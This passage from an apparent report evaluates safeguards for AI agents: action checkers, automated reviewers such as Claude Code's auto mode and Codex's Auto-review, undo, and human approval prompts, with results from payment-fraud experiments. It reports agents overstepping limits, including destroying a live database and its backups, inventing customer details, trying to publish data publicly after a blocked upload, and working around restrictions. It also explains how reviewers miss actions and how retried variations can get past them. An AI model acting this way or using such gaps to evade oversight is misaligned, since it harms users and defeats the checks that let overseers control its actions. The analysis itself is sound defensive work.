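A harder test of NEXUS used 200 plans written without reference to the rules' vocabulary. Of the 71 plans it should have blocked, NEXUS blocked 30, sent 35 to the user and allowed six. Another 40 plans needed revision, but NEXUS sent none of them back to the agent and allowed 15. Overall, it chose the right response for 44% of the plans, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Recognizing danger seems easier than deciding what to do about it. When in doubt, NEXUS mostly asks the user, so much of its protection depends on how well people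 answer its prompts.

The researchers also tested NEXUS on AgentHarm, where many harmful tasks use the same tools as harmless ones. They gave it the list of tools but not the wording of the request, and only about half of the tasks it flagged were harmful. Half of all the tasks in the test were harmful, so its warnings carried almost no information. This supports relying on the agent to refuse requests when only the wording reveals the harm. NEXUS also evaluates a plan before any of it runs, so it can't check an account number the agent hasn't read yet unless the developer submits each call as a separate plan.

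### Comparing a call with the original request

PACE is the most direct attempt to limit an agent to what the user authorized. It turns the user's authenticated request into a set of permissions with limits on purpose, resources, details, budget and duration. Before a tool runs, PACE lists the effects of the call and compares them with these permissions. It takes permissions only from the request, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't add any, even if the model follows it.

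Li and colleagues tested PACE against prompt injection on eight benchmarks with three model families. In AgentDojo, the test environment with the simulated bank, the most effective group of attacks succeeded every time against an undefended OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. With PACE, 8% succeeded, and the agent's performance on its assigned tasks fell only from 74% to 72%. PACE was much less effective on one version of InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where 31% of attacks still succeeded against the same model, down from about 50%.

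Across the full benchmarks, PACE reduced performance on legitimate tasks by at most three percentage points. But in a separate study of 1,167 cases comparing the system's parts, task success on one benchmark fell from 67% to 33%. That study used a different mix of tasks, so a company can't assume that its own losses will be as small as three points. Li and colleagues prove their formal guarantees for a stricter version of PACE than the one they tested. The tested version can restore some calls after first proposing to block them.

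In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's request names the printing firm but not its account number, which she expects the agent to find. A check against the request can show that she wanted to pay this firm, and it can reject an email to a stranger, but it can't show which account belongs to the firm. That information has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the company's existing supplier ledger.

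### When stopping an action helps the task succeed

Reddy and colleagues found a setting in which checks made agents more useful. Their airline agent's tools carried out any properly formed command, even one that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error, so neither the agent nor anyone reading its final message would have known.

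Four added checks, called gates, compare each change the agent proposes with the database and the policy. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow. With GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though no repetition has confirmed that result. Success rose because a forbidden cancellation would have left the database in the wrong state, and blocking it gave the agent another chance to handle the request properly.

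The gates varied widely in quality. All 161 of the cancellation gate's interventions were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Removing any gate except the cancellation gate from a five-gate version raised the success rate. In a retail test, where the tools already rejected forbidden changes, gates brought no gain. A company should therefore measure each rule separately, and it can build the rule into the tool itself if it controls the tool.

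Newer models can also benefit from having their actions checked. *Think Before You Act* describes JevAct, which combines fixed checks with a second model's judgment and also objects when an agent gives up too early. On telephone-support tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 74.6% of tasks without JevAct and 82.5% with it. Results on airline tasks were mixed.

### The verifier tax

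Blocking an unsafe step doesn't ensure that the task ends safely. In the result described earlier, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents seldom completed a task both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax." They list it under the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, and give the evidence their lowest certainty rating.

The original paper doesn't support that claim. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on τ-bench. It compared an agent working alone with two versions in which the same model also planned and then reviewed each action. One reviewer had only general guidance, and the other had the airline's or shop's rules. The rates of safe and correct completion were as follows.

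| Model and tasks | No reviewer | Reviewer with general guidance | Reviewer with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a reviewer, and adding one never lowered it. The models completed at most 29% of tasks, even counting unsafe successes. The "tax" in the paper's title refers to the additional processing, since runs with a reviewer used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

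Sah and colleagues also report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. This is less purposeful than the search for other unsafe routes that the survey describes. The most common violation was inventing a customer's details, which agents also did when there was no reviewer. In one case the customer was reluctant to identify himself, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated system accepted it. Anthropic's reports of Claude working around restrictions are better evidence that agents seek other routes.

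Even the 94% is doubtful. It applies to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and Sah and colleagues describe it as a share of actions in one place and a share of episodes in another. They also found invented details in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes, two thirds of which had a reviewer. The two figures seem incompatible unless the second includes calls that the reviewer blocked.

The experiment still shows that an agent may not find a way to continue after a block. It doesn't contradict Reddy and colleagues' result, because their gates looked up facts in the database, whereas the reviewer in this experiment was a small model judging its own proposals. The two studies also define success differently. Reddy and colleagues counted a run as successful if the final database was correct, even if the agent broke a rule on the way.

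A rejection message should give the reason and a permitted next step, because this information can help the agent complete the task safely. In one airline case, the reviewer told the agent that it had to verify the customer's identity before changing a booking. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely. If the agent makes the same proposal again after a rejection, the software should pass the task to a person and block further consequential calls in the meantime, since more attempts are unlikely to help. In the Sah study, 28 episodes reached three rejections in a row, after which the software let the last proposal through. Only one of those episodes ended in success.

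### Undo as an alternative to a stop

If a company can completely reverse an action, it may do better to let the agent proceed and correct mistakes afterwards. For example, if a system keeps every earlier version of a document, an agent can make hundreds of edits without asking for approval. The bookkeeper can undo any she dislikes, so no one has to judge in advance which edits are dangerous.

Undo works only if the agent cannot destroy the means of recovery, as one did at PocketOS when it deleted the backups, and if the backup contains everything that matters. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. The developer's backups restored only part of the data. A company should practice restoring its data before it relies on undo, because an untested backup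 may be incomplete.

Someone also has to notice the mistake while reversing it still helps. If the agent enters a wrong account number in the supplier ledger, correcting it takes a few seconds, but the company may have paid three invoices to that account before anyone notices. Changes to records that later payments depend on therefore need their own check, even though the records are easy to restore.

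When an agent can do damage quickly inside the company's own systems, the ability to undo it can be more dependable than a person trying to stop it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second, so a person watching the screen could at best have saved some of them. A prompt before the first deletion might have prevented the loss. A protected copy would have let the user restore the files, even if the user had approved the deletion by mistake.

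Undoing an action can't replace stopping it once its effects are outside the company's control. The company can't make a stranger forget the supplier ledger, and a false tip to the police may already have started an investigation. Banks can sometimes recover payments, but UK firms recover too small a share of scam losses for a company to rely on this. An email program's "undo send" button works by delaying the message for a few seconds, so it can't reverse an email that has already gone out.

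## Asking a person to confirm

Some serious actions need to be checked but are too ordinary to forbid, and no rule written in advance can separate the good ones from the bad. Designers usually ask a person to confirm these actions, which protects the company only if that person notices when something is wrong. In tests with bank customers and people who supervise agents, many didn't notice, although the design of the screen made a large difference.

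### Eight versions of a banking app

The most informative test, *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), gave UK adults three payments to make in an imitation mobile banking app: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop advertised on Facebook Marketplace, and an overdue tax bill. One of the three, chosen at random for each participant, was a scam, with clues such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't fit. The body that set the UK's technical standards for open banking commissioned and funded the work.

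Participants gained half the amount of each legitimate payment they made and lost the full amount of a fraudulent one. Cancelling a legitimate payment cost them a sum stated in the task, while cancelling the scam cost nothing. The stakes were small, because £1,000 in the survey was worth £1 in real money.

The researchers tested three changes to a typical app with standard fraud warnings. The first added messages that stressed how much the payer could lose. The second added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. The third made the app ask extra questions and show warnings mainly on payments that seemed risky. The researchers tested every combination of these changes, making eight versions, and each participant used one version throughout. The table shows the results for the 8,958 people who completed all three tasks.

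| Version of the app | People who made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard warnings, loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard warnings, exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard warnings, loss messages, exit buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Warnings on risky payments only | 23% | 65% |
| Warnings on risky payments only, loss messages | 22% | 67% |
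| Warnings on risky payments only, exit buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Warnings on risky payments only, loss messages, exit buttons | 6% | 49% |

Adding loss messages to the standard app cut the share of people who paid the scammer from 22% to 18%, but the benefit seemed to disappear with repetition. Among people whose first payment was the scam, the messages cut the share from 27% to 19%. Among people who made two legitimate payments before the scam, the share was 18% whether or not the app showed the messages on all three payments. The difference between these two effects is only borderline statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if people get used to warnings.

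The buttons had a much larger effect. Together with warnings on risky payments only, they cut the share of people who paid the scammer from 22% to 4%. They also stayed effective with repetition: when the scam came last, only 1% of the people using this version paid the scammer. However, people also completed fewer of their legitimate payments, 50% instead of 57%. Limiting warnings to risky payments did not reduce fraud on its own, but it raised completed legitimate payments to 65%, probably because people no longer had to get past pointless warnings.

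The kitchen invoice task is the closest of the three to the bookkeeper's case. In that task, the most effective version cut fraudulent payments from 16% to 3%, and completed legitimate payments may have risen, from 59% to 64%.

### Why the buttons worked better than the messages

Of the people using the standard app, 89% said they had read its text and warnings, so failure to read them probably doesn't explain the difference. A message works only if it makes the payer doubt the scammer's story, and the payer must then work out how to stop the payment. A button helps people who already have doubts. Akesson and colleagues suggest that some victims distrust the scammer but feel unable to stop a payment once they have started it, and that postponing removes the time pressure scammers rely on. Participants' ratings give this some support, since 83% of those with the standard app found it easy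 to cancel a payment, compared with 90% to 93% of those who had the buttons.

The buttons may also have encouraged people to cancel, since a prominent cancel button makes cancelling seem sensible. With the buttons added to the standard app, fraudulent payments fell by more than half, but completed legitimate payments also fell by a quarter. If the buttons had only made people cancel more, both would probably have fallen by about the same proportion. So the buttons seem to have helped people tell scams from honest requests while also making them warier of both.

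Agent prompts usually offer two options, approve or reject. A bookkeeper who is merely unsure about an account number has no way to indicate that, and rejecting the payment looks like giving up on the job. The experiment suggests that prompts should also let her stop without having to decide that someone is committing a crime.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the instructions told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, and real victims get no such notice. Even with the standard app, participants completed only 57% of their legitimate payments, a rate no real bank could tolerate.

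The payoffs alone don't seem to justify that much caution. Suppose the penalty for cancelling a legitimate payment equals its amount, and a participant thinks the request has a probability p of being a scam. For each pound at stake, paying yields an average of 0.5(1 − p) − p, and cancelling yields an average of −(1 − p). Paying is better whenever p is below 0.6, so a participant should cancel only when a scam is clearly more likely than not.

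Akesson and colleagues argue that forewarning participants made their experiment overstate the loss of legitimate payments. It may also have made the experiment overstate the fraud prevented, because suspicious people are more willing to use a cancel button. No scammer was on the phone to explain a warning away, or to call back the next day about a postponed payment. One payment in three was fraudulent, and at real fraud rates far more legitimate payments would be lost for each fraud prevented. Only 8,958 of the 15,888 people recruited finished, and those who dropped out may have been less patient with the app. The experiment is good evidence that offering a way out of a payment works better than showing a message, but a company shouldn't expect to cut its own losses by four fifths.

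### Warnings on real payments

A field test on Alipay, a Chinese payment platform, avoids most of these problems. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, compared Alipay's existing pop-up warning with two new ones for two months. About 4 million users saw the existing warning, which was to beware of fraud and listed common scams. One new warning, shown to 43,015 users, said that the current transaction was highly likely to be deceptive. The other, shown to 153,470 users, said that they might be the target of a scam, described a particular trick and advised them to verify the order on the official platform before paying.

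After the old warning, 0.24% of payments turned out to be fraud, compared with 0.13% and 0.17% after the two new ones. (The paper prints these rates without a unit, but its significance tests make sense only if they are percentages.) These are reductions of 46% and 29%, although Wen and colleagues report 62.3% and 45.8%. The new warnings also stopped more safe payments. Users went ahead with a safe payment after 94.6% of the old warnings but only about 90% to 91% of the new ones. For every 10,000 warnings, the more effective new wording prevented about 11 more frauds than the old one and stopped about 420 more safe payments, some of which users may have made later.

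These results deserve some weight because the money was real, though two of the researchers work for Ant Group, the company behind Alipay. Another drawback of the more effective warning is that it was false for at least 90% of the people who saw it, since their payments were safe. Customers may well stop believing such a warning once they learn this, and a two-month test reveals little about whether they would.

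Wen and colleagues had designed the new warnings after interviewing 17 scam victims. Nine had seen a warning while paying. Victims said they had taken the warning for a general notice or a fault in the platform. Six skipped it, and two asked the scammer why it had appeared. Similarly, if the bookkeeper asks the agent why the account number has changed, the agent may repeat the explanation the attacker wrote in the invoice.

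The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review by the consultancy Axiom Economics, recommends targeting warnings at risky payments because, it says, too many warnings tire people and train them to click through. The review relies partly on the Akesson experiment and adds no new trial, so it doesn't independently confirm that result. It also notes that little research has tested such measures in real settings.

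Its most useful addition is the suggestion that a warning might work better before the payment screen, for example on the marketplace where people found the goods. By the time they reach the payment screen, they may have committed themselves to the purchase and want to finish quickly. With an agent, software could alert the bookkeeper when the agent first opens an invoice with an unfamiliar account number, rather than when the job is one click from completion.

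Banks' own figures are harder to interpret. NAB (2023), a large Australian bank, reported that customers abandoned 12% of payments after unusual activity triggered a prompt in its app. NAB later reported that customers abandoned more than A$195 million in payments after alerts between October 2024 and March 2025. Neither figure separates scams from honest payments, and neither includes a comparison group, so some customers might have abandoned the payments anyway.

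The Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) gives a better indication of how Confirmation of Payee, the name-checking service, performs. At one bank, customers abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a warning that the names didn't match. About 2% of these (more than 10,000) were going to accounts listed on the country's financial crimes exchange. The others probably included typing errors, honest payments and scams that nobody had yet reported. The rate of proven scams is low, but the warning gives customers a fact about their own payment that they couldn't have seen otherwise.

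Slowing people down doesn't necessarily make them choose better. In *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 Chinese university students on imitation transfer screens. A warning lengthened the average decision from 1.7 to 2.4 seconds but didn't make students more likely to refuse. In a second experiment, 47 students refused more often when warnings were red rather than blue, and when they were phrased as commands rather than information. But the screens differed in risk only by the amount of money, so the experiment can't show whether students refused the right payments.

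*Financial fraud in developing countries* reports that, in an online experiment in Kenya, common tips for spotting scams made people too cautious without helping them tell scams from genuine messages. This was partly because genuine official messages often contain the same warning signs. A prompt that reminds the bookkeeper to look out for urgent language would have the same problem, since real suppliers also send urgent reminders.

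Larger trials could settle some of this, but two that looked promising have no results in the public registry. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, planned to compare general, personal and spoken warnings with a 15-minute wait and a block that users could lift, on about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform. Gulesci (2024), in *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, registered a trial with the Central Bank of Ireland of 3,000 people using a simulated app.

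### How often people stop a dangerous command

For agents, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in which an agent asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about how they answered the prompts.

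Testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer, a second model that judges each command in place of a person, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the reviewer let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level.

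The exact figures warrant caution, partly because Anthropic makes the product and published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated reviewer. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer whose live database was at risk would probably look more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped in the study, and a reviewer that blocked nearly everything would also have scored well. Part of the decline over a session could come from differences between people, if those who click quickly had answered more prompts before the dangerous one appeared. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

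Approval fatigue would produce this decline over a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and compares a guard that asks for approval five times with one that asks three hundred times. The second nominally provides more oversight, but its reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action late in the sequence without reading it. The example is illustrative rather than measured, though Anthropic's figures fit it.

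But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Asking less often might bring people back to that early level, but to do better, designers also have to change what the prompt shows.

A typical approval prompt gives the reviewer very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, finds that agents use the most informative displays, such as written plans and before-and-after comparisons of a file, for the rarest kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt shows a single raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever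 the script contains, which even a careful reviewer can't judge from the prompt.

Many users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In the analysis of file damage, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Adding prompts for safety may therefore lead users to turn them all off.

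### When fewer prompts gave less protection

One independent experiment complicates the idea that a company should simply ask less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. A model made the decisions for a second group. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

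The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than asking users to approve every action did. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

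Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more of the unwanted actions. Perhaps people who had already set a rule about payments felt they had already considered a payment when a prompt for it appeared later. An "ask" rule only postpones a decision and doesn't itself protect the user, so anything the agent should never do needs a block.

Yan's figures imply that the group that judged every action stopped roughly 60% of the unwanted ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's group answered only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions such as purchases and deletions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that people can be useful reviewers when they understand what they are approving and the job is short.

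That record isn't good enough to justify accepting riskier requests. If a model takes on a doubtful task because a person will confirm each step, the company is relying on someone who may approve a harmful step along with the others. Confirmation can catch some of what refusal misses, but the designer should decide which requests the model refuses as if confirmation might fail.

### Single actions and whole plans

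Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This difference alone doesn't prove that people examine plans carefully and approve commands without checking them, or that a company should ask rarely and about the plan as a whole.

A plan describes the agent's approach in ordinary language, and reading one takes less time than answering 50 prompts. Rejecting a plan early also wastes little work. If the agent proposes to empty the shared folder when the bookkeeper wanted to delete only her own drafts, she can see the mistake before the agent touches a file.

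But the two rates don't show that people are better at catching danger in a plan. A user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as finding it too ambitious or thinking of something to add. Most single commands are harmless, so a rejection rate of 3% could be close to correct. The people who ask for plans may also be more careful, or have harder tasks. To find out, someone would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for one group and in a single prompt for another, and count how many people in each group stopped it.

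Some questions also have to wait until the agent has opened the invoice, because a plan written earlier can't show a changed account number. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end. This suggests that people will tolerate a few well-placed interruptions, but it doesn't show that the interruptions protect them.

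A reasonable design uses both levels. The bookkeeper approves the plan once, and software then lets routine steps pass without asking her. It interrupts her only if the agent departs from the plan or finds a fact that changes the decision, such as a new account number.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers to make it clear whether an action is reversible, and to let people reject an action and the overall approach separately. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Someone who has approved 20 payments may just be tired, so the software shouldn't take this as permission to make the 21st without asking.

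### A payment prompt, before and after

Suppose the agent is about to pay the printing firm's invoice, which shows a new account number. A typical prompt would look like this:

> The agent wants to use send_payment
>
> payee: Printing firm; amount: 4200.00; account: ending 0846; reference: INV-2291
>
> Approve / Always approve / Reject

The bookkeeper is likely to approve this, because nothing tells her that the last four digits matter. This version is better:

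> This invoice gives a bank account you have never paid.
>
> Printing firm, invoice 2291, £4,200
>
> Account on this invoice: ending 0846, first seen in an email today
>
> Account you have used before: ending 2215, 31 payments
>
> If the new account is wrong, you may not get the money back. The payment is on hold.
>
> Keep on hold and ring the firm on the number in our ledger / Cancel this payment / Stop all work on this invoice / Pay the new account

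The first line describes what is unusual about this payment, because the Alipay victims dismissed warnings that seemed general. It leaves out any claim that the invoice is probably fraudulent, because that would usually be false and the bookkeeper would learn to ignore such messages. Showing the old account beside the new one gives her the missing fact, as the name check does for bank customers.

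The choices apply the most important result of the Akesson experiment. If she is unsure, she can keep the payment on hold, and the next step is written on the button. She can cancel only the payment, or stop all work on the invoice if she thinks the whole thing is suspicious. The new version has no "always approve" button, since clicking it once while tired could remove the check from every later invoice.

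Ordinary software should fill in this text from the ledger and the bank's records. If the agent wrote the text, an instruction hidden in the invoice could make the agent describe the new account as already verified. The phone number must also come from a record that the agent can't change without a separate check.

The prompt should appear only when the account is new, so that the bookkeeper doesn't get used to clicking through it.

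No one has tested this prompt, so the company should test it before relying on it. With the bank connection switched off for the test items, a colleague could alter the account numbers on a few invoices and count how many the bookkeeper stops with each version of the prompt. The colleague should also count how many genuine changes of account she cancels, because a prompt that made her reject everything would also stop every altered invoice.

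## Letting a second model review actions

People approve so many dangerous commands that the makers of coding agents have begun using automated reviewers to check commands instead. To decide which confirmation prompts a reviewer can replace, a company needs to know what information the reviewer gets, how often it errs, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

### How a call passes through auto mode

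The best-documented reviewer is in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design as of March 2026. Anthropic has since changed parts of it, and auto mode is now the default for new interactive sessions.

Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, which settle most of the calls they match. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous calls bypass the reviewer. Claude Code then lets through most read-only calls and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can reverse. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and tasks the agent hands to other agents.

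The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's messages so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes everything the tools returned, so instructions planted in a file or web page can't reach the reviewer. Anthropic tried including both, and the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

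Removing the tools' results also removes facts the reviewer may need. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the printing firm, and the agent proposes to send £4,200 to the account number on a tampered invoice. The planted instruction can't influence the reviewer, but the reviewer also can't compare that account number with the firm's old one in the ledger, so the payment appears to match the bookkeeper's request.

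Ordinary software can supply the missing fact. Before a command that might discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks for itself whether any exists and shows the reviewer the result. A company can similarly attach its own notes to a tool's result. For example, after the agent looks up the printing firm, a note could give the reviewer the account number on record.

A separate scanner checks tool outputs before the agent reads them. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the scanner adds a warning for the agent. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner, mislead the agent, and make the agent propose a tool call that still looks like what the user wanted.

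### What the reviewer blocks

Auto mode forbids a few actions, mainly sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can't approve these in conversation. To go ahead, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewer blocked it.

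Most of the rules are less strict and block an action only if the user hasn't asked for that exact action. They cover actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of a code project). In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

The reviewer therefore mainly protects users from the agent. If an employee tells the agent to pay a forged invoice into a named account, the reviewer accepts that specific instruction as consent, so the agent itself still has to refuse.

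A user can also forbid something in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. A user who needs the restriction to last can put it in a deny rule instead.

### What happens after a block

The agent receives the reason for the block and can then look for a safer way to continue. In most sessions, the reason is only the name of the rule. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. If the user approves the action, it runs and auto mode resumes. One careless click can therefore let through an action like those the reviewer has just rejected, but this prompt is rare enough that people may well read it.

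In the March version, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. Now it blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so the agent could keep proposing variations until one got through. If the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each variation, at least one of five would get through about 61% of the time. A company that leaves an agent working overnight should set its own limit, after which the run stops and waits for a person.

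Claude Code also denies a call when the reviewer gives no usable verdict, so a fault in the reviewer doesn't let the call through.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March, Anthropic reported error rates for a two-stage reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and had instructions to block when in doubt. The second reconsidered only the calls the first had flagged, and reasoned in writing before deciding.

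| Calls tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False stops | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false stops from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it more than doubled the misses. For coding that is probably a sensible trade-off, since after a false stop the agent usually just has to retry once. For payments the first stage alone might be better. If a company makes 60 payments a month and the reviewer flags 8.5% of them, someone has to check only about five.

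The 17% miss rate is the most important of these figures and also the least certain. It comes from about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that no one noticed, which the reviewer may miss more often. But the reviewer may miss fewer actions now, because Claude Sonnet 5 has become the default reviewer and Anthropic has strengthened the system since March.

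In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that ambiguous requests can cause this problem, and that missing context about the user's systems also creates risks. The bookkeeper would help the reviewer by writing "pay the printing firm at the account in our ledger" instead of "sort out the printing firm's bill".

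### Serious harm in flagged sessions

To learn whether auto mode prevents harm in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

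Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode included harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rates differed at every severity level tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the share is 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. Anthropic gives no counts that would rule this out.

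Users also chose their mode, which could bias the result in either direction. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the agent could do more serious harm there. People who chose auto mode may have given the agent longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong.

The grading may also favor auto mode. Any harmful action that the reviewer model checked went ahead only because that model approved it. If the grading model resembles the reviewer, it may underrate the harm of the same actions.

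The comparison shows that manual approval often failed to prevent serious harm, and it gives no sign that auto mode made things worse. But it can't establish that switching a given user to auto mode would more than halve the risk. To test that, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random and compare serious harm across all sessions, flagged or not.

### The prompt-injection test

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test agents with planted instructions. The firm wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each 10 times against each agent. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The firm also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose reviewer is called Auto-review.

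| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The perfect score is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded. The Codex result is better evidence that a reviewer helps, since successful attacks fell from about 137 in 720 to 42.

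The complete system could still be vulnerable, even though no attack succeeded against it in the tests. Running one scenario 10 times gives less information than running 10 different ones. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all such attacks, up to about 4% of the others could still work at least once in ten tries. The firm also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can adjust an attack to the system in use. The firm ran the tests through its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into either company's browser extension.

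Willison accepted that a reviewer works better than constant prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) described an attack on auto mode reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex depends less on its reviewer because it does most of its work in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what the agent can touch. Under the usual limits, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can generally work only in the current project and has no network access. Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

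*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

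The sandbox limits the damage even when the reviewer is wrong. It is less useful for an agent that pays invoices, because every payment has to go outside the sandbox. The reviewer also never checks actions inside the sandbox, so the agent could still delete a colleague's work there.

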